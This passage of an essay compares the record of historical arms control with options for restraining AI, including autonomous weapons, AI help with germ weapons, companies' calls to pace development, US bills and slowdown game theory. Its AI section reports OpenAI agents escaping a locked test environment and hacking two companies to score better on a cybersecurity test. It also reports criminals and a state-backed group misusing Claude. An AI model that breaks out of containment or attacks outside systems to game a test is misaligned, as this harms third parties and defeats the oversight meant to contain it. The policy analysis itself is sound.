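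The zero for limits on numbers is too harsh. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, kept limits on their long-range nuclear forces in one form or another for more than fifty years, until the last one expired in February 2026. Such limits apply in peacetime, when governments can manage complicated rules and nobody has to make decisions mid-battle. They also become harder to renew when a third country's arsenal matters. China was never part of those agreements, and Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) reports an estimate that China's arsenal doubled between 2020 and 2025.

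### How much nine cases can show

Even if each of the eight factors had only two possible scores, there would be 256 combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. A factor could also match the results by luck. If every score were a coin toss, a particular factor would have about a 2 percent chance (10 in 512) of matching at least eight of the nine results, and the chance that at least one of eight independent factors did so would be about 15 percent. The substitute column matches eight, if "partly" counts as a match for the mixed result on land mines.

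That is a reason to take substitutes seriously, but it doesn't settle the matter. Anyone who fills in the table today knows how the wars turned out, so they will find it easier to see a substitute for a weapon that armies gave up. The nine cases are also famous ones, not a random sample.

### Studies of many agreements

Larger datasets avoid some of these problems, but most of them measure something other than whether states kept their promises.

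*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines the oversight of 128 arms control agreements in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Nearly 40 percent have none. There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Wan and colleagues argue that agreements without enforcement have nothing to slow their collapse. Yet the ban on blinding lasers has lasted without inspectors, while the treaties on intermediate-range missiles and long-range nuclear forces had inspections and have both ended. Governments insist on inspections mainly where cheating would be most dangerous, so these cases don't show that inspections are useless.

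*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examines why some governments sign a treaty but never ratify it. The researchers tested whether the gap between signing and ratifying was linked to the number of verification measures, the procedures for handling disputes and violations, or whether the treaty had two parties or many. They found no statistically significant link to any of these. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. The researchers suspect domestic politics explains the gap, but their data can't test that.

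Security seems to affect which countries join weapons treaties. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* used survival analysis, which studies how long something takes to happen, on the ratification of three treaties. It argues that democracies, and countries in regions where many others have ratified, are more likely to join, while a threatening environment delays or prevents ratification. If so, a treaty's members are disproportionately the countries that gave up least by joining, and their good behaviour makes the treaty look more effective than it was.

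Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period, which gave 29 episodes. In 18, outsiders could easily tell military from civilian versions, and all 18 produced some kind of agreement, though victors imposed three of these on defeated countries. The other 11 episodes produced only four agreements. They classified the episodes themselves, but they left out technologies such as engines and semiconductors that would have given their theory more support. Their result covers whether countries reached agreements, not whether they kept them, and the 18 include aircraft and submarines, whose agreements did not hold. Countries have also shown restraint without an agreement. American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times, partly because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one, but both countries still cancelled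 their programmes.

Lippert's *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (2024) is the study that comes closest to measuring success. It scores 22 agreements since the First World War by how long they lasted, whether they still apply, and whether the parties went to war, and it counts 13 as full successes. Lippert then looks for combinations of four conditions that accompany success or failure: rivalry between great powers, limits on national forces, demilitarised areas, and an outside body with real authority.

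Four of the treaties Lippert assessed limited the national forces of rival great powers but had no demilitarised area or strong outside body. Two of these failed and the other two succeeded only in part. Four others kept forces out of a particular place, such as the Åland Islands in the Baltic, and Lippert counts all four as successes even though they involved great-power rivals. This fits the good record of bans on deployment, but he excluded humanitarian bans such as the one on land mines.

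Lippert's four conditions allow 16 combinations, and the 22 agreements he studied fall into nine of them. The agreements for Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine (the Minsk agreements) all had the same combination, but he scored the first two as full successes and Minsk as a complete failure.

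## What the record implies for AI

People already abuse AI, so predicting that they will doesn't require a comparison of nine cases. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that a criminal had used its programming tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal sometimes demanded more than $500,000 not to publish the data. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign against about thirty companies and government agencies, which it blamed on a group backed by the Chinese state. The group got into a few of its targets' systems, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

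Sexual deepfakes are far more numerous. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not separate altered photographs of real people from invented figures, so the number of victims is unknown.

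AI models also do harm that no person intended. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No person chose to attack those companies, so this was an accident, not abuse. A test in which a model breaks into a practice network isn't abuse either, though it shows what a criminal could do with the model.

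The weak version of the inductive claim, that someone abuses every powerful technology at least once, is true of AI. The strong version, which requires heavy and repeated abuse, is arguably true of AI image generators. It is harder to defend for AI as a whole, since OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 and most of what they do with it is harmless. Neither conclusion helps a government much, because it needs to know how much abuse to expect and whether it can prevent the worst kinds.

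### Electricity, a weapon or many separate things

The forecast depends on what AI is compared with. If AI is like electronics or the internal combustion engine, it belongs on Meselson's list of technologies, all of which people exploited for war. If it is like the weapons that governments have tried to restrict, an attempt to restrict it has roughly even odds of succeeding. If it is a collection of separate applications, no single forecast covers them all.

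Holly Elmore (2023), in *The “technology” bucket error*, argues that "technology" is too broad a category to forecast from, because a plough, a hair clip and a computer virus have almost nothing in common. Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks AI could be described just as accurately as a weapon as it is as a technology or, once it matches human abilities, as an "alien mind". Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, mostly agreed but defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb that, like "lying is bad", strong evidence can override.

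Rules of thumb are most useful when we know little about the case in front of us. We know quite a lot about AI, so "technologies get abused" is less useful here, even though a pessimist could defend it as a rule of thumb in the same way. The "alien mind" comparison can't support a rule of thumb because there are no past cases to count.

Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity and conclude that a ban on all military AI would be unworkable. "No AI" is a less clear rule than "no gas", because people disagree about what AI is. Scharre and Lamberth liken such a ban to states agreeing in the late nineteenth century to fight without any industrial technology. Those states would have had to decide whether an army could move its troops on civilian railways or make its weapons in factories. Much military AI is just as mundane, such as software that predicts when a vehicle will need repairs.

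But states restricted gas and exploding bullets without having to give up industry. The rules on submarines and bombers failed because of how armies and navies used those weapons in war, not because nobody could define a submarine. Scharre and Lamberth therefore think states may be able to limit particular military uses of AI, and that each limit should be as narrow as the ban on bullets meant to explode inside the body.

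This argument works better for weapons than for the general-purpose models that companies now sell. A factory had to make gas shells separately from fertiliser, but the same AI model can fix a security flaw for one customer and exploit it for another. Von Neumann's point that nobody can separate the useful techniques from the harmful ones applies especially to AI. Narrow limits on such models have to cover how people use them or who gets access, because the ability is part of the product.

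### How AI scores on the factors

The eight factors used to compare past cases give different answers for different parts of AI. These scores are judgements, like the earlier ones.

| Factor | Building the strongest models | Autonomous weapons | AI help with germ weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Very high | High | Low for most states |
| Substitute | No | Partly | Yes |
| Capable actors | A few companies | Many | Many, if strong models are public |
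| Violation visible | Data centres yes, algorithms no | Rarely | Rarely |
| Rule clear | Only for limits on computing power | Disputed | Yes |
| Fear of reply in kind | Little | Some | None for terrorists |
| Revulsion | Some | High | High |
| Timing of a ban | After wide use of weaker models | After first use | Before wide use |

Like bombers and submarines, building the strongest AI models scores badly on usefulness and substitutes, the two factors that best matched past results. AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases was that nobody could collect the benefits of geoengineering or faster vaccine trials. That doubt hardly applies here, because AI companies already earn money from what they build.

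The small number of capable actors is more encouraging. Training the strongest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Governments can find data centres of that size and cut off their supplies.

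That concentration matters less once a company publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone with enough hardware can then run the model and remove its safeguards. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best of these "open-weight" models was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. AI companies disagree about how dangerous open-weight models are. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic did not sign an industry statement defending them and warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, although it said it had never advocated a ban.

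Verification is the hardest problem. A missile with clever software can look exactly like one without. Scharre and Lamberth consider four ways around this:

- *Inspect the software.* Inspectors might expose a weapon's weaknesses to a rival, and its owner could install different software as soon as they left.
- *Limit something visible.* States worried about swarms of small killer drones could ban all small armed drones, however stupid. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads.
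- *Regulate behaviour.* Rules could specify how an unmanned warship must act near other ships. This doesn't work for hidden uses, such as AI in the command of nuclear weapons.
- *Restrict chips.* This depends on chip-making staying in few hands. Export controls help at first, but they also encourage the excluded country to build its own industry.

The last method suits limits on building powerful models better than limits on using them. AI Impacts points out that it is difficult to apply even to building, because a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same as one updating a search engine. A nuclear power station under construction is much easier to recognise.

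### Help with germ weapons

AI could remove one reason biological attacks have been rare. The cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to make effective biological weapons, and an AI model might give the next such group the expert advice it lacks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because the company could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons.

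In the earlier formula, AI raises N, the number of people who could carry out an attack, without changing p, the chance that any one of them does. Suppose that 1,000 people could start a deadly epidemic and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 1 percent. If AI raises the number of capable people to 100,000, the chance is 63 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers. Even with AI's advice, an attacker still has to obtain, grow and spread the germs, and could fail or get caught at each step.

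Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that whether people can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and testing. That is true while the developer controls the model. For open-weight models, others have to provide the protection, such as companies that refuse suspicious orders for DNA.

A rule against AI helping people make biological weapons is still one of the more promising narrow limits. It is clear, hardly anyone objects to it, and companies lose few customers by obeying it. But it has to stop almost everyone, while the treaty on biological weapons only had to restrain governments.

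### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person deciding on each one. Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that governments should ban such weapons before armies adopted them, as they had done with blinding lasers. It saw the same reasons for both bans: public revulsion, danger to civilians, doubts about existing law and the risk that the weapons would spread. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had warned that autonomous weapons needed no rare materials and could become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Human Rights Watch also pointed out that a ban would not affect self-driving cars, just as the laser ban did not affect other lasers.

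Crootof replied that the two weapons have little in common. She combined her list of factors that help a weapons ban succeed with Watts's, making twelve in all, and found that only one, pressure from campaigners, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Such weapons were already in use, and they can react faster than any person and fight where no person could survive. They don't have to cause unusual wounds or kill indiscriminately. There was no agreed definition of "fully" autonomous, so it would be hard to tell when someone had broken the ban.

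Human Rights Watch accepted that blinding lasers would not have transformed war and that autonomous weapons might, but thought this made a ban more urgent. A ban may well be more urgent, but the same potential makes governments less willing to agree to one. Crootof has the better argument about whether a ban would hold. The proposal to ban all small armed drones avoids the problem of definition, but both sides in Ukraine now depend on them.

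The talks since then have gone much as one would expect from Crootof's list, and they have not produced a treaty. Human Rights Watch wanted formal negotiations to begin after December 2016 and to produce a treaty within one or two years. Instead, a United Nations group of experts began meeting in 2017, and governments agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. The group decides by consensus, so any major military power can block it. In November 2025, 156 countries in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution urging the group to finish its work, but the United States and Russia were among the five that voted against. Under its mandate, the group was to report to a conference in November 2026 on what an agreement might contain.

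Crootof expected states to be more willing to regulate these weapons than to ban them. She suggested a general agreement to which states could add rules on particular subjects, such as who is accountable when a weapon kills the wrong person.

Some restraint has come from companies instead. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter urging their employers to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional. The American government itself chose to give up germ weapons and blinding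 lasers, but in this case it punished a company for showing restraint.

### The companies ask for limits

OpenAI paused its own training because of the July 2026 break-ins. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. AI Impacts had found that opponents of nuclear power and of vaccine challenge trials still cite accidents and scandals from decades earlier, so one memorable incident can influence policy for a long time.

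A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. A few days later, Willison put the number of signatories at 1,324. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

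By September the requests were more urgent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts:

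- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, or to use it internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much stronger model could not help to build its successors for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.
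- The government could block models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei still opposes a pause. He considers it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while still restricting Chinese access to chips. As a first step, the two countries have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

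In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. His figures are the middle of a wide range. A 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait, which, if continued, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The company also postponed one training run by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

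Lifland supports most of the proposals but thinks they are too weak. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown will probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China refused a deal, he would resume research as slowly as possible without letting the United States fall behind.

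Other critics doubt that the companies should set their own limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes Amodei's view that federal law should leave states free to go further and not shield companies from lawsuits. But he considers even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate".

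*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why the companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't, and Anthropic's delays show that a company can act alone, though Lifland's estimates show that this achieves little when everyone else carries on. But Sacks has reason to question the companies' sincerity. Anthropic has so far given up only days or weeks, and many states in the arms control record gave up only what they could easily spare.

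### Bills and restricted releases

Congress has been slower than the companies. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy had a bill for an AI "kill switch" and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on either (*Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

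Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three more detailed proposals made by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill on audits, incident reports and risk assessments for the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards.
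- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm others in ways nobody intended.

None of these bills is law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. An industry that asks for regulation may want rules that suit it, but these bills would at least bind its competitors too. AI Impacts suggests that AI might need bodies as cautious as the ethics boards that held back vaccine challenge trials.

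Companies can also restrict who uses a finished model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Two months later it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind in hacking, holding back a model like this gives defenders a useful few months to repair their systems, but it isn't a lasting restraint.

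### How long a slowdown could last

In March 2026, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, assessed whether people could slow the development of dangerous AI. He finds rules within one country more promising than international ones, because governments already make aircraft builders and drug companies prove that their products are safe, but he is still fairly pessimistic about such domestic rules. Agreements between rivals such as the United States and China are much harder.

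People often describe that rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may not be one, because a country that wins the race could still lose control of what it builds. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country gets to superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. To turn this into a score, suppose that a surviving world led by your country is worth 100 points, one led by the rival 40 and a shared one 70, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to win. Your country's average score is then:

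| | The rival waits | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 63 | 16 |
| **You rush** | 50 | 33 |

A government does better by matching its rival, whether the rival rushes or waits, so an agreement to wait could hold without anyone enforcing it. But if a shared world were worth less than about 56 points, rushing would always be the better choice. A government that considers the danger imaginary will also rush, whatever its rival does.

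Even two willing governments would have to check on each other. Carlsmith thinks computing power is the best thing to control because so few companies make the chips, but better algorithms gradually reduce how much of it a developer needs. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the first project could take anywhere from about one and a half to four years.

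AI progress would probably slow during a pause because fewer people and chips would be working on it, although AI that does research could speed it up again. Finding every secret team of programmers would take surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening. He compares the problem to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors to catch the Soviet Union violating it.

Restarting would also be difficult. Before a country could build its next model, an international body would have to examine the evidence that it was safe, and that evidence might reveal how the model works. If Chinese experts sat on the body, Americans would expect their secrets to reach China, and the Chinese would have the same concern about American experts.

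Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts they could do so for decades. He also worries that enforcing a slowdown could put too much power in the hands of one government or project, or let authoritarian countries catch up. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and so has an interest in AI development continuing, but Lifland, who wants much more restraint, also thinks the United States can't slow down for long without China.

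Maas reached a similar view of the obstacles in a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay. He wrote that AI lacks many of the features that helped restraint in the past, such as a long development path with nothing profitable along the way. But he noted that the record of restraint is better than states' interests alone would suggest, and better than people at the time often expected. He treats restraint as a backup in case nobody finds a way to make advanced AI safe. He adds that law can work indirectly, for example by steering investment away from the hardware that a dangerous line of research needs.

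AI Impacts expects social norms to carry over to AI better than anything else in its case studies. It suggests that the world would be much safer if people thought of building AI in defiance of the rules as they think of infecting someone without permission. But the taboo on geoengineering took hold when hardly anyone worked in the field, and thousands of people have already built careers in AI.

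### When one violation could be too many

A few years of restraint with some cheating would count as a success for most of the weapons in the historical record, but it might not be enough for AI. AI Impacts points out that the danger from earlier technologies mostly grew with how much of them people built. For example, someone worried about nuclear waste would consider two nuclear power stations about twice as bad as one. But a single AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case controlling AI as well as governments have controlled nuclear power would still be inadequate.

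Suppose ten developers want to build such a system, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. If nobody stops them, the chance of catastrophe is 89 percent. A treaty that stopped nine of the ten would be a great success by the standards of arms control, but the remaining 20 percent chance would still be higher than any government would accept from a power station.

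Cutting the risk from 89 to 20 percent is still a large improvement, which is the main reply to people who dismiss imperfect restraint. Delay can reduce the risk further. If restraint holds for three years and researchers use that time to halve the danger from each system, the one remaining developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, even if the treaty then collapses.

Delay also has drawbacks, because safe and powerful AI might cure diseases or prevent other disasters. Bostrom has argued that, for people alive today, a pause of more than a few years would rarely be worth it, since many of them would die waiting. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations. He estimates that about 0.75 percent of people die each year and that the yearly risk of some other catastrophe ending civilisation is about 0.1 percent. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it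 lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years of safety research could easily do that, but he is less sure about later ones.
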